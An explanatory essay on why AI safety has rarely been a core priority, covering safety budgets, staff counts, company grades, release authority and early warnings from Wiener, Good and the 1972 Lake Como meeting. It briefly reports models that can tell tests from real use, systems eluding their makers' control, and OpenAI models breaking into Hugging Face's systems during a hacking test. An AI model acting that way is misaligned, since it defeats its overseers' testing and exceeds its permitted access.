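# Why AI safety has rarely been a core priority in government, industry and defence, and what that means for society's response to advanced AI

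## What does it mean to make AI safety a core priority?

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. People have warned about powerful machine intelligence since the 1950s, and governments, companies and armed forces now employ staff to reduce the danger. Employing these staff does not show how highly these organisations rank safety among their aims, since an organisation can have a safety office and still make its major decisions for other reasons.

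In November 2026, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), compared the US government's treatment of cars with its treatment of AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. However, the government has largely trusted AI companies to police themselves. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

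For the frontal crash test, NHTSA engineers belt a dummy the size of an average man into the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman into the front passenger seat, then drive the car into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour. Instruments record the force on the head, neck, chest, pelvis, legs and feet. Five stars mean a chance of serious injury below 10%, and one star means a chance above 40%. Anyone can read the procedures, the reports and the data.

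The government does not approve cars before they go on sale, which makes the contrast with AI less sharp. Under the rules in NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025), car makers self-certify, meaning that each maker judges whether its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. But makers do not write those standards, and the law requires NHTSA to state them in objective terms. NHTSA's compliance office also tests new vehicles at random. A maker that finds a safety defect must tell the agency and the owners and provide a remedy, and a violation can cost it up to $27,168.

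A willing government could not simply copy the crash test either. NHTSA adds a test to its ratings only if an objective procedure for it exists, and few such procedures exist for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which a car in a crash test cannot do.

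### The senses of AI safety

People use "AI safety" to mean preventing several kinds of harm. In an accident, a system does damage that nobody intended, as when a medical chatbot invents a dosage or a coding tool writes a program with a security flaw. Misuse is when a person uses AI to cause harm deliberately, for example by cloning a voice to commit fraud. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for AI systems that operate beyond anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet do this, though the relevant abilities were improving. By the autumn, the Associated Press was writing of alarming reports of systems that eluded their makers' control, but these cases don't meet that definition if the makers can regain control. The remaining harms are everyday ones, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and false information.

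Researchers disagree about whether AI safety includes everyday harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They suggest that many researchers would accept this definition but in practice use the term only for catastrophes that future systems might cause. They object to the narrower usage because a field's boundary affects whose work gets funded and whom politicians consult, so a narrow boundary can exclude people whose work would prevent harm. Bengio's group, by contrast, has narrowed the scope of its report. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the group dropped these topics from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the work of a United Nations panel.

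The research literature is broader than the public debate suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that can cause models to fail. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as a continuation of older engineering research on reliability. However, their search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums and most of the preprints where researchers discuss catastrophic risk, so the proportions they found are a poor guide to the field as a whole.

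From here on, "AI safety" has a meaning between the broad and narrow ones. A hiring program that wrongly turns away thousands of qualified applicants is a safety failure, because it malfunctions and does serious harm. Whether an employer should let a program choose staff at all is a question for AI ethics, the study of what is right, fair and legitimate in making and using AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw a similar line. Even their broad account of safety excludes questions about power and legitimacy, since answering them well need not reduce any harm.

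Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm, and security with defence against deliberate attack. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver notice accidental corruption. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so protecting against attack requires cryptography with a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but vulnerable to hackers, and a medical system may protect its records well but misjudge some patients because of bias. Misuse is harder to classify. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a persuasive letter intends harm but hasn't broken into any system, and Bengio and colleagues include such harm among the risks an AI safety report should cover.

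System safety is an engineering discipline older than modern AI, with roots in fields such as nuclear power and defence. Its practitioners identify the ways a particular machine could do harm in a particular setting, and ask for evidence that the risk is tolerable before anyone uses the machine. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote the international standard's definition of safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Engineers make their argument in a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. The tolerable level can be a number. Four common grades limit how often a safety function may fail, from at most once in ten demands at the loosest grade to at most once in 10,000 at the strictest.

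A general-purpose AI model has no single use to which such a number could apply. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that aviation has no generic test for every kind of aircraft either, and that engineers should assess a model for each critical use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that defining AI safety as a branch of engineering would exclude theoretical work and proposals for regulation that also aim to prevent harm.

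These differences matter when people ask whether safety is neglected. Suppose two legislators question the same AI company. It spends millions on testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nothing on testing whether a hiring tool built on that model treats older applicants fairly. Both legislators have the facts right, but the one who most fears catastrophe concludes that the company takes safety seriously, while the other, whose constituents cannot get interviews, concludes that it neglects safety.

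Researchers divide along much the same line. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, and 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. Both camps complain of too little investment but disagree about what more money should fund. Some critics on the ethics side also argue that concern with human extinction draws talent and funds away from helping people whom AI already harms. That charge depends on the two camps competing for the same money, which a study of co-authorship cannot establish.

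### Four marks of a core priority

A goal is a core priority for an organisation when it has its own money, its own staff, the authority to delay or stop other work, and checks by people who do not gain from going ahead. Money and staff are the easiest to count. *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, includes a request for $211.9 million for vehicle safety. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, gets $10 million a year. The comparison is rough, because NHTSA's figure pays for rule-writing, enforcement and research as well as crash tests, and road injuries in the United States run into the millions each year. But it gives an idea of what a government spends when it intends to examine a product itself. A priority can also weaken over time. Across all its work, NHTSA went from the equivalent of 782 full-time staff in fiscal 2025 to 590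 in fiscal 2026, and it has asked for 544 in fiscal 2027. The same request lists deregulation alongside safety among its aims.

Authority and independent checking are harder to see from outside, and an organisation can lack them for a long time before anyone notices. Imagine an AI company with 2,000 employees. Sixty of them work on safety with their own budget, and the company's published principles put safety first. Ten days before a launch, the safety team discovers that the new model can be coaxed into helping a stranger break into a hospital's computer network. The head of safety asks for a month's delay. The head of product, whose bonus depends on the launch, has the final word and allows four days. Nobody outside the company sees the finding, and the launch announcement truthfully describes the model as extensively tested.

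This company has money and staff for safety but lacks the other two marks. Its safety team does useful work and may even repair most of the fault in four days. But the team cannot delay the launch, and no outsider can contradict the announcement, so safety gives way whenever it conflicts with the company's other interests. The company could change this by letting someone whose pay does not depend on the launch delay it, and by letting an outside tester see and publish the finding.

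Countries are similarly uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a study from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries using public information. Most had relatively good institutions and organisation but were weaker in technical testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study excluded military AI and would miss any checks that governments keep confidential.

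The marks describe how an organisation makes decisions and cannot prove that its products are safe. A company with all four may still miss a fault that nobody has a test for. The marks can also conflict. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the government might then alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Because the centre's purpose is to carry out checks, it is doubtful that more money would make up for a loss of independence.

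### Who pays when a judgement is wrong

The head of product in the imaginary company need not be careless or greedy to risk a break-in. A month's delay would lose the company sales, while a break-in would harm the hospital and its patients. Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality, and the decision-maker has little reason to avoid it. Roytburg and Miller see the same incentive across the market, where profit depends more directly on what a system can do than on its restraint.

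Customers only partly correct this bias. NHTSA's crash ratings tell buyers how well a car protects the people inside it, which buyers have an obvious reason to care about. A pedestrian has no say in the sale. The hospital in the example is in the same position, since it may never have bought anything from the AI company. Companies do bear some of the consequences of failure, and Bengio and colleagues point out that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. Self-certification works tolerably well where the maker bears most of the harm from its own mistakes. Where other people bear it, the maker has a conflict of interest in judging its own product, and random tests and penalties like those car makers face matter far more.

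Several kinds of institution face these pressures. Public and private research funders decide which questions scientists can afford to pursue. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose models and choose when to release them. Civilian agencies write rules and test products, and many also buy AI for their own offices. Defence ministries buy and use AI for military purposes, often in secret and with attention to what rivals are doing.

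### Three views of the record

Many people who work on AI safety believe that governments, companies and militaries neglect it, and that this is dangerous because AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to test or control them. They are right only if safety gets little money and authority relative to the risk, and if more of both could reduce that risk. Budgets and staff lists help to check the first condition but provide almost no evidence about the second.

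Others think it was reasonable to give safety a low priority, or that it still is. Their best starting point is the "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues, who do not take this side. Evidence about the risks of AI arrives slowly, and policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm. Delaying AI also postpones its benefits in medicine and science. A government had a fair defence for spending nothing on AI safety when programs could barely label photographs, but it is hard for supporters of this view to say when that defence stopped applying. Bengio and colleagues also warn that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave a society exposed to the risks.

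Khlaaf and Myers West take a third position, that the AI industry has taken over the word "safety" and weakened the engineering standards behind it. If they are right, a company's spending on safety is weak evidence that safety is a priority, since the money may pay for tests that make a system look acceptable without showing that it is. Someone who thinks safety is merely underfunded would welcome a doubling of that budget, but Khlaaf and Myers West would first want to know what level of risk the tests are meant to rule out and who chose that level.

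## How much money, staff and authority does AI safety get?

Nobody has a full account of what the world spends on AI safety. Researchers and journalists have counted what they can see from outside, such as papers, job titles, budget lines and the written rules on who approves a release. Every count has gaps, some large enough to change the answer.

### Safety's share of research papers

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's systems, present much of their best work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026, a small team classified all 55,794 papers these conferences had accepted since 2019. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

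| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers misbehaviour by AI systems and dangers from the most advanced models, which is narrower than preventing serious harm of every kind. A paper on a medical program that fails on unusual scans would probably fall into the second class, and one on biased hiring software into the third.

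The team acknowledges that the lines between these classes are blurry, and it published its instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper so that others can check the doubtful cases. A harder problem is that an abstract contains only what its authors chose to stress. Safety has become a more respectable subject since 2019, so some of the rise may come from researchers relabelling work they would have done anyway. But relabelling seems unlikely to explain the whole jump from nine papers to 999.

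Some of this work also improves products. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Another 457 are about alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its makers intend and so makes a chatbot easier to sell. Only 55 papers cover testing for dangerous capabilities, nine cover containing untrusted models, and three cover biological risk. Researchers on those subjects often publish in reports and preprints, which the count excludes, so the true imbalance is probably smaller.

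A much broader count gives a similar share. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, trained a classifier to search a vast collection of academic articles for anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. The conference team found 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, and the conference share in 2023 was 1.5%. The two shares are close because ETO also divides by a far larger body of AI research, including work that would never appear at a machine learning conference.

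ETO found that annual output roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023 (a 312% increase). Its classifier sometimes includes articles that have little to do with safety and misses those published only in Chinese. Its data also end just before the steepest rise at the conferences. The 2% figure is therefore out of date and based on a loose definition. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so it is hard to argue that other scientists ignore safety research.

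### Research and staff inside the companies

Most conference papers come from outside the frontier AI companies, but those companies' priorities matter more for what reaches the public. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to measure those priorities using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's online index. It uses a Google language model to estimate from each title whether the item is about safety, then fits a trend for each company.

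Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, the company best known for caring about safety. The author suspects that Anthropic's reputation mostly dates from around 2023, but adds that the people who build its products may just have started to publish more. The data cannot settle which explanation is right. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so a few posts can change its trend, and blog posts on a company's front page are not directly comparable to papers in an index.

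Publication counts have a more serious flaw when companies keep research secret. If a company publishes 100 papers a year, ten of them on safety, and then withholds 60 of the others to avoid helping competitors, safety's share of its publications rises from 10% to 25% without any additional safety work. Counts can also understate safety work. Engineers who build filters against misuse or watch for break-ins may publish nothing, and the January count's author knows safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

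Staff can be counted even when results are secret. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) concludes from what it calls a rough estimate that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the number at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

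It is unclear who counts as safety staff in this estimate. The term could cover researchers who study deception in models, testers who attack models, moderators who close abusive accounts and lobbyists who discuss regulation. The average also obscures a wide range, from around 200 people at OpenAI to a reported two or three at xAI. The 11,000 include sales, legal and office staff, so safety's share of technical staff is presumably higher than 3.4%. The estimate is precise enough to show that less than a quarter of these companies' staff work on safety, but not to distinguish 3% from 6%.

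Headcounts can also fall quickly. A former OpenAI researcher said that nearly half of one group had left the company by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The group worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

### Grades for company practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to judge what companies actually do. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The best overall grade was a C+.

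| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | F |
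| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

A safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding which risks to test for and what to do about them. "Existential safety" means preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, and it is the industry's weakest area. Eight of the companies were also graded in the previous edition, in late 2025. Since then, one grade has risen (Meta), four have fallen (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) and three have not changed. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may account for some of the decline.

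The grades depend heavily on the reviewers, who each decide how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute publishes only averages, so outsiders cannot see where reviewers disagreed. Companies that publish little tend to do badly, whatever their internal practices. Only five of the nine answered the Institute's questionnaire, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, which measures agreement with a political position more than product safety. These two indicators could lower a company's score slightly, but not enough to turn an A into an F. The broad ranking is more trustworthy than small differences, such as the one between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3.

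### Public money

ABC News put CAISI's budget of $10 million a year at about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which would therefore have around $80 million. The United States has roughly five times as many people as Britain, so it spends about three cents per resident on its centre, while Britain spends more than a dollar. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

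To show how small CAISSI's $10 million budget is, people often compare it with what the industry is building. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's figures from October, or about $74,000 for every dollar that CAISSI receives.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is poor. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years and also serve ordinary cloud computing and advertising, while CAISSI's budget mostly pays for a year's work by one small office. The comparison leaves out what companies, universities, charities and other governments spend on safety. There is also no reason to expect the two sums to grow together. Amazon could build a second data centre to serve more customers with the same model, for example, and the model would not need further testing.

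A fairer comparison would be between a company's spending on safety and its spending on building and running its models. Companies do not routinely publish their safety spending, but it can be roughly estimated. If each of the 373 safety staff in Olson's estimate costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the total is $373 million. Epoch AI's dataset *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, or about 107 times the estimated cost of the safety staff.

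This calculation is still crude. It compares the safety staff of four companies with the computing bill of one, which overstates safety's share. But it also understates that share, because much of the bill pays for answering customers' requests and safety teams need computing power too. In 2023, OpenAI promised safety work at least 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The $1 million is a guess, but even if it were three times too high, the ratio would be about 1 to 320, hundreds of times less extreme than 1 to 74,000.

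With a budget of $10 million, CAISSI must rely on the AI companies for access to their models and often for help, which makes it harder to contradict them. A tester needs computing power to run a model through thousands of trials, and has to hire people whom the companies also want. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of CAISSI's annual budget on computing in a little over two hours, and of UK AISI's in less than 18 hours. Neither body has to match the companies' spending, since checking a model costs far less than building one.

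### Who can stop a release?

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. Top leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. The Index's reviewers want OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group. That would strengthen the group against other executives, but its members would still work for the company whose product they were judging.

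OpenAI has used its authority to slow its own AI development. In July 2026, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

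These delays slowed OpenAI in a competitive market, so its framework has some practical effect. However, the public was using Astra by October, and the executives who decided when the safeguards were good enough stood to gain from the release. Outsiders cannot tell whether they would have accepted a six-month delay.

Authority is less clear at the other companies. The Index's reviewers could not establish which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' approval. They found no procedure at xAI that tied release decisions to breaches of the company's own danger thresholds. The three Chinese companies had published no safety framework. Anthropic, which received the best grade for governance, has promised third-party audits, which can expose a bad decision but do not by themselves prevent one. It is also one of four companies that have weakened earlier promises to pause.

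No federal law requires an American company to get permission before it releases a model. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but companies can decline to take part. But ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described this as the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI.

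The department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the security concerns behind it. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's response to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

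The US government can therefore block a model, at least for 18 days. But it acted after the release, used a law written for another purpose, and published no evidence that others could examine. Anthropic itself argued that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", if a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. CAISI has no power to block models, and neither does UK AISI, which tests them with the companies' cooperation.

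The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, and it has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it would usually be acting against one that people already use.

AI safety research has grown very fast from a tiny base, and the leading companies now pay hundreds of people to do it. Safety researchers at frontier AI companies have far more colleagues than in 2019 and a much better chance of publishing at a major conference. Their power to block decisions has grown much less, and an executive still usually decides whether to delay a launch.

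## Why did early warnings have so little effect on AI research?

Warnings about intelligent machines are almost as old as electronic computers. In 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Later warnings came from well-known scientists, some of whom AI researchers knew personally. The researchers read and debated these warnings, and in 1972 a group of them spent five days in Italy discussing the dangers, but most of them then returned to their previous work.

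### Three warnings

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice, so the programmer no longer fully controlled how it played.

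Wiener saw danger in both the speed and the goals of such machines. A machine may finish what it is doing before people understand it, and being able to switch it off doesn't help an operator who doesn't know when to. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output, it may bankrupt him by filling warehouses with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener thought armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. They would have to train these machines on war games, and if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, a machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people had to give a machine the purpose they truly desired and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

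Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the journal *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is "not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel was right that a machine has no will, but the bottle factory ruins its owner without one, by following his instructions. Years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel was still writing of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

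I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes at Bletchley Park, wrote about machines more intelligent than people. Good (1959) argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of progress. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962) added that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict.

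But Good also urged researchers on. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the paper's most famous sentence, Good calls it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the sentence often leave out that condition, as Gizmodo pointed out. Good wrote mostly about how the brain works and how to build the machine, and left the problem of making it docile to others.

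Joseph Weizenbaum's fears extended to even simple programs. Between 1964 and 1966, at MIT, he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists suggested that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, whose introduction the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted, he argued that there are tasks computers "ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them.

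This is mostly an argument in AI ethics, since Weizenbaum would have objected even to a program that relieved patients' symptoms. But he also feared that the public would overestimate what computers could do and make bad decisions about how to use them, which is a safety concern.

John McCarthy, who had helped to found the field and ran an AI laboratory at Stanford, wrote a hostile review. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) asked whether a program that gave psychiatric treatment would be immoral if its makers tested its benefits and side effects with the precautions customary in medicine. This standard was demanding, and AI would be safer today if developers had followed it. However, while McCarthy could accept tests, he did not want outsiders to be able to stop research. He complained that the technology assessment movement, which wanted to study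 the effects of new technologies in advance, was seeking the power to approve scientific work.

McCarthy made a better point when he asked how a poor graduate student could be sure to avoid research that Weizenbaum would call obscene. The warnings gave researchers reasons to worry but very little to work on. A student convinced by Wiener in 1960 had no established method to learn and no obvious place to apply for a grant.

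### The meeting at the Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie, who directed AI research at the University of Edinburgh and had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park, tried to get his colleagues to take up the subject. In August 1970 he began asking the Rockefeller Foundation to support a conference on "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence worker". The conference took place in June 1972 at the foundation's Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, under the milder title of "social implications". In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) reconstructed the conference from archived letters and other papers.

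The ten official participants were all men. They included McCarthy, researchers from IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi, and Robert Taylor, who had earlier run the Pentagon office that funded much of American AI. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor", was the only one from outside the field. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended, but the villa's director listed her among the wives, and the records do not show what she contributed. The villa's director wrote afterwards that the group had badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

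On the first and last days, Michie handed out a survey that asked when machines would match adult humans, on a scale from five to 50 years, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual takeover. Cordell Green of Stanford wrote an outline of the discussion. Participants feared that people would lose freedom as machines took over decisions, and lose control of systems too complex to understand. They imagined automated networks running cities with no regard for human values. They thought computers might help "political megalomaniacs", and also help democratic governments watch, persuade and coerce their citizens. They also foresaw "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

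The group also discussed remedies. Governments might monitor access to large databases, and researchers might write programs that could understand other programs, so that people kept control of complex ones. But the statement the participants signed at the end committed nobody to any action. It acknowledged that computing had increasingly important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree". McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate".

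McCarthy favoured waiting because he was optimistic. In a speech he drafted for the meeting, he wrote that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". If that were true, a problem that was hard in 1972 would be easier later, and early work on it would be wasted. The argument depends on the helpful tools arriving before the harm. It also assumes that people will still be free to change course by then, which is doubtful if the competition the group predicted has already begun.

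Michie had a more immediate worry about funding. The British research council had asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, to assess AI research, and Michie knew before the conference that the report was likely to move money away from his laboratory. In April 1971, Michie's plan for the meeting had listed only threats, such as unemployment, damage to people's self-image and military dangers. By June 1972, the agenda also covered benefits, and Green's outline gave them about as much space as the risks.

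Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous" and attributes it partly to the threat to funding. The letters show that the agenda softened as the threat grew, but they do not prove that one caused the other, and Powell says more research is needed on each participant's motives. The charge is fair against McCarthy's claim that it was too early to speculate, since the group speculated for five days. It is weaker against the view that it was too early to act, because someone in 1972 could honestly list the dangers of a technology and still have no idea what to do about them.

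The group also made no arrangement to return to the subject, which is harder to excuse. The participants could have agreed to meet again once a program reached a certain level of ability, or asked one member to report every few years. Michie tried to continue the work himself. He sought £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that the others seemed to offer "rather little support". He then tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time to secure the money and participants. He also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh. Michie was one of the best-connected people in AI, so his failure suggests that his colleagues' lack of interest mattered as much as any shortage of funds.

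### What the money was for

The Rockefeller Foundation had also given $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. The armed forces gave far more. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), the decisive change came in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. Its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, considered AI a key to better military command systems. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, according to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, and gave most of the money to MIT and Stanford.

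ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review and without requiring particular results. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. McCarthy and other leading researchers felt little pressure to produce applications. They could therefore have spent some of the money on Wiener's problem, but they were more interested in making machines reason, see and understand language, which ARPA was willing to fund. Military funding therefore does not explain why they didn't work on Wiener's problem, at least in the 1960s.

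This freedom shrank after 1969. ARPA's computing office gave AI its own budget line, so managers had to justify it. In November of that year, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Communications of the ACM dates the restriction on ARPA itself to a law of 1973. Congress was responding to public concern during the Vietnam War that the armed forces had too much influence over universities. Funding for the main AI laboratories did not fall much, but the armed forces demanded more in return, including interim reports and tangible results.

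ARPA's work on speech is an example. In 1971, the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech, and its advisers set a target of 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room. The HARPY system came closest to meeting the target, and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, so researchers and managers quarrelled over the result, and the agency ended the programme. When it returned to speech in 1984, it agreed the tests with researchers beforehand and helped to run public evaluations every year, so good techniques spread quickly.

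A funder could evidently set up careful, independent tests when it wanted to. These tests measured how accurately a system recognised words. The National Research Council mentions no similar series on what might happen when a system failed, or on what its owner might do with it. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, feared that governments would use speech recognition to listen in on telephone calls. He also wrote that the programme's chief sponsor saw it as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield", but neither possibility affected a program's score.

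In 1983, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The programme had four broad goals: to advance machine intelligence and fast computing, to transfer university research to the defence industry, to train more scientists, and to build the networks and chips that they needed. DARPA chose three applications to impress the services: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. These sums, in millions of dollars, include Strategic Computing:

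| Year | Basic AI research | Applied AI research | Total federal funding | Applied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 58% |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94.0 | 157.1 | 60% |
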